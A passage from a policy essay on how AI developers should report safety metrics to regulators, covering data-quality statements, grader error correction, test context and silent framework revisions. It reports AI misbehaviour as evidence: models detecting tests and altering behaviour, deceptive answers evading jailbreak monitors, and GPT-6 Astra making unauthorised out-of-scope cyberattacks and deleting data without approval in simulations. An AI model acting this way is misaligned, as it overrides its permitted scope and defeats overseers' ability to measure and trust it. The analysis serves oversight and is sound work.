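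Developers could easily add the accountable executive's name beside each metric. Those who don't want to publish names could give them only to the regulator.

### Blame, caution and empty titles

The first worry is that a company will name someone expendable. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready. He was the only executive they fined, although the decision to go ahead was not his alone.

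Abarca ran the area that failed, so it isn't obvious that he was a scapegoat. But a developer could easily give a safety researcher the title and leave the release decision with the chief executive. The regulator should reject any accountable executive who can't stop or delay a release. If the chief executive can overrule that person, the company should record each time it happens, so that the chief executive is responsible for the decision.

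People who expect blame may also report defensively. The quarterly reviews descend from CompStat, meetings that New York's police began in the 1990s, where commanders had to explain their precincts' crime figures. The police commissioner later asked former federal prosecutors to examine the crime reports. In 2013 they found errors that made crime look lower, and the patterns partly supported claims that some precincts were downgrading offences on purpose. In the federal government, the Energy Department and the Small Business Administration would not let GAO watch their reviews because an auditor's presence might inhibit open discussion.

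An engineer may not admit in a meeting that a safeguard is failing if a regulator is taking notes. The regulator can leave the discussion private and still demand the figures presented and the actions that resulted. It should also treat a missed target that is reported much more leniently than one that is concealed. The British test of reasonable steps helps because a manager who reports a bad result promptly and acts on it has a good defence.

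The best-supported objection to naming a goal leader is that the title comes with no money. When GAO asked goal leaders an open question about their difficulties, 16 of the 46 mentioned limited resources. Across-the-board budget cuts took effect in March 2013, just as the Interior Department's bureaus were planning their summer hiring. The department hired nearly 20 percent fewer young people than the year before and missed its youth employment goal. The goal leader could not have prevented the cuts. Another leader, who worked on securing nuclear materials, said that uncertain budgets may tempt agencies to set lower targets.

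GAO has since advised the government to dedicate funding, staff and technology to goals that several agencies share, and to appoint co-leaders for continuity. The EU code similarly requires developers to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can check this by asking the accountable executive what she requested for the safeguard and what she received. If she asked for 20 more testers and got five, the regulator should next question whoever refused the rest.

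## Disclosing how good the data are

An accountable executive can honestly vouch for a figure and still be wrong, perhaps because the grading software misread the answers or the testers missed an obvious attack. The report therefore needs a data-quality statement, in which the developer explains where the figure came from, how staff checked it and how far off it could be.

The US performance act of 2010 lists five items for such a statement, none of them specific to government. For each goal, an agency must disclose how it verified and validated the data, where the data came from, how accurate they have to be for their intended use, what limitations they have at that level of accuracy, and how it will compensate for those limitations.

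### The five items for a refusal rate

The table applies the list to the developer whose model refused 9,800 of 10,000 harmful requests, against a target of 95 percent. The details are hypothetical.

| Item | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | An engineer outside the testing team recounted the results from the raw logs and found all 10,000. Outside specialists read 500 of the requests and judged that 460 would help a real attacker if the model answered them. |
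| Sources | Contractors wrote 7,000 requests in May, and we took 3,000 from attacks on our public product. Our own model graded every answer. |
| Accuracy needed | We use the rate to decide whether to release the model. An error of less than 3 percentage points would not change the decision. |
| Limitations | The grader misses 20 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Only 10 percent of the requests are in languages other than English. |
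| Compensation | People labelled 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers so that we could correct for the grader's errors. The corrected refusal rate is 98.7 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 98 to 99.8. We will add 2,000 requests in other languages before the next release. |

GAO defines verification as assessing whether data are complete, accurate, consistent and timely, and validation as assessing whether they are appropriate for the measure. A recount would verify that no file was lost, but validation requires someone to read the requests and judge whether they are too crude. In the example, the specialists considered 8 percent of their sample useless to an attacker. If the same share of the whole test is useless and the model refused all of those requests, it refused 97.8 percent of the rest.

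The White House budget office explains "intended use" by contrasting a drug trial, which may need very precise data to protect lives, with a decision about how to improve a programme's outreach. For a safety metric, the accuracy needed also depends on how close the result is to the target. With a result of 98 percent, the developer could be wrong by almost 3 points and still meet its target of 95 percent, but at 95.5 percent an error of one point could turn a failure into a pass. Nobody knows before a test how close the result will be, so the developer should plan enough test cases and human grading for a close result.

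Disclosing a limitation is useful when it shows which way the figure is likely to be wrong. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, reports the average number of days it takes to process inquiries from people who have trouble with travel screening. It discloses that the average excludes the time it spends waiting for travellers' documents, so readers know that the full wait is longer than the average. The Social Security Administration could have added a similar sentence about callbacks.

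Compensating for data limitations should change something, such as the reported number, the decision or the next test. Homeland Security partly met this requirement by stating that each of its measures was reliable, but it gave readers no way to check. It did better on disaster preparedness, where states assess their own capabilities in different ways, by explaining that federal officials help with the assessments and review them against federal guidance.

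### What agencies disclosed when the law required it

American agencies have a long record of leaving this information out. In February 2000, GAO reported that most agencies' plans for that fiscal year gave only limited confidence that their data would be credible. Most lacked procedures for checking the data, and they generally did not discuss how to deal with known limitations. Some causes were outside their control. For instance, the Education Department had to report on a national drug-prevention programme for schools, but each state decided what information to collect. A developer that relies on business customers to report misuse of its model would have the same difficulty.

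Congress tried to fix the problem that year with the Reports Consolidation Act. The act requires each agency head to assess the completeness and reliability of the agency's performance data in the letter accompanying its annual report. The agency must also describe any "material inadequacies" in the data and what it is doing about them.

GAO's *Performance Reporting* (2002) covers the first reports under the act from 24 major agencies. Only five put the assessment in the letter: the Energy and Labor departments, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other 19 discussed data quality to at least some degree elsewhere in their reports.

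None of the 24 agencies reported a material inadequacy in its data. Yet the internal watchdogs, called inspectors general, at 11 agencies had listed data quality as a major management challenge or raised concerns about it under another challenge. The Labor Department stated that it had no material inadequacies, while its inspector general ranked the quality of programme and cost data among the department's more serious problems. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency and the states reported inconsistent data because they used different definitions.

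Budget office staff objected that a problem identified by an inspector general isn't always a material inadequacy. GAO agreed, but pointed out that none of the 11 agencies had addressed whether their problems were material. An AI regulator could prevent this omission by requiring developers to list every known criticism of a metric, including criticism from their own staff, and respond to each one.

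The agencies also had a very easy standard to meet. Under the budget office's guidance, data counted as reliable if managers used them regularly and neither refused nor showed a "marked reluctance" to do so. BP's injury rate would have passed this test because managers used it readily, even though it misled them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared its data reliable largely by repeating the guidance. The National Science Foundation instead hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to check selected measures. The firm concluded that any errors would be too small to change a reader's view of whether the foundation had met its goals. This is a much better standard because it judges the accuracy of the data by the decision that depends on them.

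By 2015 the five-item list was in force, and GAO examined how six agencies had applied it to 23 of their top-priority goals. All six described in general terms how they ensured the quality of their data, but only 3 of the 23 goals had a discussion covering all five items. All three goals belonged to Homeland Security, whose detailed discussion covered only 10 of the 14 measures behind them. A regulator should therefore require a data-quality statement for each metric.

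The agencies gave different explanations. Labor relied on a signed statement from its secretary that the data were complete and reliable, and its officials said they hadn't been fully aware of the requirements. NASA had an internal database with a field for verification material, but did not publish everything in it. It also argued that the items did not suit goals it tracked through milestones, and GAO replied that they apply to those goals too. The Defense Department saw no "major management value" in discussing data quality in its annual reports. Such a discussion may add little for managers who can look up the details internally, but Congress doesn't have that access.

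The audit suggests that agencies asked for a data-quality statement will usually write one general paragraph and apply it to everything. It doesn't show that the data behind the other 20 goals were bad, because GAO looked only at what the agencies published.

In GAO's 2013 survey, whether agency managers felt they had enough information about the validity of their performance data was the strongest predictor of how they rated their agency's use of such data. The link could run in both directions, because people who use data also learn how good they are. GAO chose the six agencies partly by their managers' answers to this question. NASA and Labor came from the top third and Homeland Security from the bottom third, yet Homeland Security published by far the most about its data. Six agencies are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator should ask insiders whether they trust a figure rather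 than assume they do because the agency published a full statement about it.

AI developers leave out much of the same information. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examine what outsiders would need to evaluate common safety claims. For a claim that a model refuses 94 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, they find that developers typically withhold the prompts, the instructions to the graders and the reason for the threshold. They argue that the more depends on a safety claim, the harder it often is to reproduce. They are arguing for new rules at a major AI research conference, and they list typical gaps without counting how often each occurs. But they also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average company scored 40 out of 100.

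### What a clean test proves

A developer may report that its testers found no failures, but how strong this evidence is depends on how many trials they ran. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, and a model with a higher rate would have a smaller chance. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

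A developer that wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If users of a popular product make a million harmful requests a year, a 1 percent failure rate means 10,000 harmful answers, compared with 1,000 at 0.1 percent.

The rule applies only when there are no failures. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. The approximation is also poor for very small tests. With 10 trials and no failures, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

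The assumption of independence is a bigger problem in AI testing. A tester might take 10 ideas for an attack and write each in 30 ways. If all versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the developer has closer to 10 trials than 300, and the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. A data-quality statement should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of prompts.

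The bound also covers only requests like those in the test. Real attackers don't choose requests at random, and they will repeat whatever works. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80 percent of them, 300 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.25 percent.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them quickly. To correct for the grader's mistakes, a developer needs two numbers. Here, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The developer estimates both from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already labelled. The correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is:

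true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate includes both the harmful answers the grader catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. The formula removes the false alarms, then scales the result up to include the harmful answers the grader missed.

Suppose the grader flags 2 percent of answers as harmful, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.01 divided by 0.79, or about 1.3 percent. Out of 10,000 answers, about 127 are harmful, and the grader flags 101 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,873 harmless answers, so about half of its 200 flags are false alarms.

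When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the grader never flagged a harmless answer, the true rate would be 2.5 percent. With a specificity of 98 percent, it would be zero. Even if people label 1,000 harmless answers and the grader passes 990 of them, uncertainty about its specificity alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.9 percent. A developer could use that range to show that it meets a 5 percent limit on harmful answers, but not a 1 percent limit.

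*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives error rates for a real grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the other 94. These are respectable scores for that task, but a safety grader with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 3.2 percent of harmless answers. If it flagged 2 percent of all answers, the formula would give a true rate of −1.4 percent.

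A negative result means the calibration set doesn't match the test or that chance has pushed the estimates too far apart. The developer should report that its grader can't measure a rate this low, rather than round the result up to zero and report a perfect score. It should also have people check the flagged answers or label a larger calibration set.

The formula also fails when the grader is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 30 percent and a specificity of 75 percent, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate changes the result by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also requires the calibration answers to be independent of the test answers.

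A subtler problem is that the grader's error rates can change. A developer may calibrate a grader on answers from last year's model and reuse it on a new one, which works only if the grader is equally accurate on both. If the new model gives harmful help in vaguer terms, the grader might catch 50 percent of it instead of 80, and the true rate would be 2 percent instead of 1.3. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave deceptive answers that got past every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. A grader that was accurate on honest answers could be far less accurate on deceptive ones.

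Developers can reduce this risk by having people label a random sample of the new model's own answers. They can then take the failure rate that people found in the sample, add the grader's failure rate on the full test, and subtract the grader's rate on the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares this method with the formula. Whichever method a developer uses, it should publish the raw rate, the corrected rate, the calibration counts and a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides such an interval for the formula and a way to choose calibration examples that makes it narrower.

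### When the test itself misleads

Even a perfect grader can't show how a model behaves in real use if the model behaves differently during the test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, says that models now distinguish between tests and real use and "alter their behaviour accordingly". It concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder.

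When a model seems to recognise a test, as Grok 4.20 sometimes did, developers should report the results for those cases separately. Suppose the model that refused 9,800 of 10,000 requests said in 3,000 cases that it might be in a test, and refused all 3,000 requests. It answered 200 of the other 7,000, so its refusal rate was 97.1 percent when it expressed no suspicion. The difference doesn't prove that the model refused because it suspected a test, since obvious requests may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. The developer could find out more by rewriting the same requests to resemble real conversations and rerunning them. Even 97.1 percent might be too high, because the model may have suspected other tests without saying so.

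Weak elicitation is a different problem. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model's dangerous abilities. Similarly, testing a safeguard with unskilled attackers makes it look stronger than it is. Both errors make a model look safer, so a developer with a release date has little incentive to look for them.

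The EU code already requires developers to explain how they drew out a model's abilities. A good data-quality statement would also give the hours testers spent, the tools and number of attempts they allowed, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If a model completes 30 percent of attack tasks with one attempt, 38 percent with five and 45 percent with 25, 45 percent is a minimum. The developer can compensate by assuming a higher score when choosing safeguards.

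Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. According to the transparency index that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model will seem more dangerous than it is if it has memorised the answers to a hacking test, and safer than it is if it has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety test. The second error is worse. A developer that reports a refusal rate should search the training data for the test requests, report how many it found, and give a separate result for requests written after training ended.

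Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers list each safety claim with its scope and sources of uncertainty, including elicitation choices and changes to the model between test and release. They also propose that a claim should no longer support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold if the developer can't show the evidence even to confidential reviewers. A regulator could adopt the same rule, which would put developers at a disadvantage if they kept evidence secret.

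### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index's main limitation is that Anthropic's own models did the grading. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

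Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal work records as data. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that in July the company sampled 20 percent of its activities each week, and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic also compared the tasks with a set from January and found no increase in wholly new kinds of work for people. This check is useful because the index would exaggerate Claude's share if employees had moved on to work that it didn't count.

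Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator would still need to know how large the error could be and in which direction.

Sampling error would be less than one percentage point for a random sample of 15,000 tasks, but grader error could be much larger. The February figure seems to limit grader error, because a grader that often wrongly classified tasks as led by Claude would have reported more than 1 percent. But by August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, so the grader probably had many more borderline cases to classify. If it misclassified one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the true share of tasks that Claude led would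 be about 19 percent. That would still be a large increase since February, but a regulator with a threshold at 20 or 25 percent would reach a different decision.

Anthropic could benefit from an error in either direction, since a high share may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators. The simplest remedy is for employees who know the work to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic could then publish how often their ratings differed from Claude's. A model from another developer could provide a further check, although it might make some of the same errors as Claude.

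Other figures in the same post have different limitations. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that its AI agents made in August. That count doesn't show how many harmful actions the system let through, which Anthropic could estimate by having people review a random sample of the decisions it allowed. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. Measuring computing power more precisely wouldn't remove this limitation, which is one of validity.

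Outside evaluators have to disclose limitations too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions. It also disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know they can't check much of the reasoning.

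METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that the estimate might hold only for well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. Improvement on less tidy work might have sped up less, and the available tests would not show the difference.

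The uncertainty affected a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When informed people disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should report the disagreement alongside its own conclusion. The regulator can then treat the threshold as possibly crossed and ask for the corresponding safeguards while the developer gathers better data.

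## Giving the context and recording changes

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that its new model misbehaved seriously about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be true because OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, while AISI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises. An official who received only one of these figures, without an account of the test conditions, could easily misjudge whether the new model was safer.

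Even an accurate figure needs context. An overseer should receive it with the results for earlier periods, the target, a comparison group, how much people used the system, the test conditions, the cause of any missed target and the planned response. Test conditions matter more for AI developers than for government agencies because developers create the situations they measure, whereas agencies mostly count things that would happen anyway.

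### The conditions behind the Astra result

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AISI used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, an AI agent has to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise. The agent is allowed to attack certain listed systems, earlier attempts have failed, and it seems to have internet access by accident. AISI ran each scenario five times. Other AI models simulated everything the agent touched, so nobody was harmed.

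A pre-release version of Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this activity, to see how the model itself behaves. AISI often tests models this way. Its *Incident Report*, about an earlier test that went wrong, explains that AISI uses deliberately permissive conditions to find out what models can do.

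The 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, and OpenAI also monitors the released model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. The figure is also not an estimate of how often the model without these safeguards would attack in ordinary use, since few customers give a model a hacking exercise that it has already failed several times.

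The figure shows that the underlying model has this tendency and that, in the same test, it was stronger than in earlier models. The released product therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. AISI measured a risk indicator, but a regulator would also need the matching control indicator, which is the share of attack runs that the classifiers stop. If the classifiers stopped 95 percent of them, about 1.5 percent of all runs would still include an attack, compared with almost 6 percent if they stopped 80 percent, which is close to Sol's rate without classifiers.

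The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's early results, which the table shows next to the final ones.

| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Instructions | Runs with out-of-scope attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Early results | Standard | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Early results | Explicitly restrict internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Final results | Standard | 29.2% |
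| Final results, ten scenarios that provoked the most attacks in early testing | Standard | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| The same ten scenarios | Explicitly rule out everything not listed | 4 of 49 (8%) |

Someone could quote 52 percent to alarm a regulator or 0.4 percent to reassure it. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the 29.2 percent covers only the most severe stage of an attack, while the results for the ten scenarios seem to include lesser unauthorised actions. AISI made the simulation more realistic after its early tests, which may explain part of the rise from 12 to 29.2 percent.

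According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved worse as a result, which would make the figure too high. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers acted against real systems after wrongly concluding that those systems were simulated. Some runs also ended before the model had got far, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

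Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network in every uninterrupted run. AISI later disclosed that a setup mistake had given both models more access to internal systems than it intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once an intruder is partly inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in. AISI's disclosure took only a few sentences and helps readers avoid confusing these two abilities.

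The September figure of 29.2 percent also applies to only one version of the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. AISI would need to repeat its test before a regulator could apply the figure to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Comparison and exposure

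OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol was well designed. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool and had both models continue each task from the same point. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Because both models had the same tasks, a difference in workload can't explain the gap. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which readers could not have learned from Astra's lower total.

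One of its jailbreak tests is a less even comparison. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, so those earlier models scored worse than Astra. OpenAI warns readers about this. Adding an equal number of prompts written to get past Astra would make the comparison fairer.

Comparisons with earlier periods can also mislead if test conditions have changed. AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use in a test changes both the agent's measured ability and the field's apparent rate of progress. If a developer raises that limit between reports, some of the apparent progress comes from the higher limit.

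For metrics from real use, the most important context is how much the system was used. Suppose a developer counts 40 misuse incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next, while conversations grow from 2 million to 6 million. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 per million conversations to 10. A regulator needs the rate to judge the safeguards and the count to judge total harm, so the developer should report both. The unit of use also matters, because an agent that works alone for twelve hours has many more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. A developer whose customers are switching to agents should count actions or hours as well as conversations.

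### Explaining a missed target

A developer that misses a target should say how much of the shortfall its explanation covers. Suppose the target is a 95 percent refusal rate and the model refuses 9,300 of 10,000 harmful requests. The developer blames a new jailbreak, which accounts for 150 of the 700 failures. Had the model refused those 150 requests too, its rate would still have been only 94.5 percent, so the jailbreak explains only part of the shortfall.

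The planned response should include the action, its owner, a due date and the result the developer expects. If the only plan is to fix that jailbreak, the developer should forecast 94.5 percent. Readers can then use the next report to test the diagnosis, because a result of 93 percent would mean that the fix failed or that new problems had replaced the old one.

### Changing a metric

Developers often have good reasons to change a metric. When they change one, they should give the old and new definitions, the date and the reason, and restate earlier figures under the new definition. For example, a developer that decides in the autumn to count partial answers as failures would regrade the answers it stored in spring and summer.

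| Refusal rate | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 97.0% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| New definition | 94.8% | 94.1% | 93.5% |

The new definition accounts for 3.5 points of the fall from 97.6 to 93.5 percent, and worse performance accounts for the other 0.6. Without restated figures, the regulator might attribute the whole fall to the new definition. The restated figures also show that the model was getting worse all year, while its score under the old definition rose steadily.

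A developer can restate past results under a new definition only if it keeps the raw answers or can still run the old model. Otherwise, it should report at least one period under both definitions and mark the break in the trend. AISI will face this problem when it corrects the starting position in its network simulation. A later model might do worse than Astra only because the exercise has become harder, so AISI should rerun Astra on the new version.

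The dated change log in OpenAI's system card for Astra is useful but uneven. In one entry, OpenAI reports that it updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, which gives readers a starting point for the next comparison. In another, it reports that it corrected the results of a health test because of a misconfiguration, but it gives neither the old values nor the new ones. In a third, it says it removed a chart "to reduce confusion". That may have been sensible, but a regulator should still have the old chart on file.

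Dropped metrics are easy to miss because nothing appears in their place, so a report should list each one with its last value and the reason it was dropped. When OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file that hijack a model), it explained that recent models had saturated them. A developer could still rerun such a test occasionally, in case a later model starts to fail it.

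### Silent revisions

Safety frameworks and the thresholds in them also change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this change a reader could learn about from the developers' own accounts. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

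For each material change, Zhu checked the developer's changelog or announcement. The change was announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the developer named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what happened to it. If the account didn't mention it even in general terms, the change was silent. The silent revision rate is then:

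strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In the eight pairs for which the developer published some account of the changes, 118 of 392 material changes were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30 percent. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account and so has no rate. One of them is the June 2026 revision, in which xAI dropped its honesty threshold and made dozens of other material changes. If Zhu had counted xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate would be 71 percent.

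Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It replaced that example with acceleration from "historical rates", but described the levels as sharpened in its announcement. Developers did not fully announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

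These numbers don't show that the frameworks became worse overall, since developers also added 173 commitments and some weakenings may have been wise. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be more eager to describe what they have added.

The coding deserves some caution because no second person coded the changes independently. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely on which changes were material, but their agreement on which were announced was below the level usually needed for even tentative conclusions. Still, their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58 percent, so a different coder might move the result by several points without reversing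 it. However, models from one family may share misreadings, and Claude's developer is one of the companies under study.

The lenient rate also depends on judgement. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, he reclassified 84 changes from silent to partially announced. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If Zhu counts changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Even so, a regulator who relied on developers' summaries would miss many changes.

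California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. The EU code requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet either requirement with general descriptions that leave the individual changes hard to find, and that a list of every material change and its direction would be more useful for auditing. In its account of its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments to pause development, but it didn't fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it didn't mention at all.

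A regulator needs reasons to judge a change, but it can ask for them only if it knows about the change. The list of changes should therefore be compulsory, even if the reasons are brief.

The best format is probably a short list of the material changes, attached to a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic published such a copy with its next revision, and it showed all five material changes. The company's written summaries alone did not fully identify two of them. A marked-up copy doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones, so the list is still necessary. Old versions must also stay available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog.

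### What to put in an internal-use report

Context is especially important for models that developers use internally, because outsiders can't try them. The American laws don't specify what these reports should contain, but two guides from 2026 suggest what to include.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue that this use is safe. Waiting for the public release would be too late, since Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide recommends key indicators for each type of threat and suggests that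 developers give regulators the indicators about insiders confidentially.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, organise their questions under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their definition of internal use includes models that are also on public sale, as long as staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. They ask how long agents work without human direction, for instance, and whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors. They would give priority to four disclosures:

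- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

This is a sensible minimum, but it omits exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. A regulator who learned that monitors had caught 20 serious incidents would not know whether the agents had worked for a thousand hours or a million. The longer list does include these models' share of the computing power used to run models inside the company. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing such details could reveal a company's strategy or push competitors to speed up, so exposure belongs in the confidential report.

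They recommend a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. It would be separate from the system card, because much internal work isn't connected to a particular release. Its depth would depend on how much the risk had changed. If little had changed, the developer might need to do little more than confirm that the last safety argument still holds. A weakness of this approach is that the developer decides which changes are significant. A regulator could reduce that discretion by listing some changes that always require a report, such as letting agents run unsupervised for longer than before.

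### Excuses and bulk

All this context could make reports worse. A developer can bury a bad result in explanations, and an office with a small staff may miss it. When American agencies were required to discuss their data, they mostly wrote general paragraphs, and developers could do the same with context.

Regulators can limit both problems by setting standard fields and a length limit. Each metric would get one page with the same fields in the same order, starting with the result and the target. The developer would have to quantify the cause of any missed target, and write "none" if it has no comparison group instead of deleting the field. Supporting material would go in an annex.

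AISI's result would fit on such a page in fewer than 70 words: "AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with cyber classifiers off, in 100 simulated hacking scenarios, running each five times. The model attacked outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten high-risk scenarios, explicit limits cut unsanctioned actions from 52% to 8% of runs. AISI did not test the released safeguards, and the model may have recognised the simulation."

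A length limit forces developers to leave things out, and they will be tempted to move the awkward parts to the annex. Any limitation that could change the regulator's decision should therefore go on the page itself. If an official would need ten pages of caveats to use a figure, the developer should probably report a different one.

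## How the regulator checks a self-reported figure

A regulator can check a reported figure in five ways, ranging from an hour of arithmetic to a full audit. The table shows how each applies to the developer whose model refused 9,800 of 10,000 harmful requests, a rate of 98 percent against a target of 95 percent.

| Check | What the regulator does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
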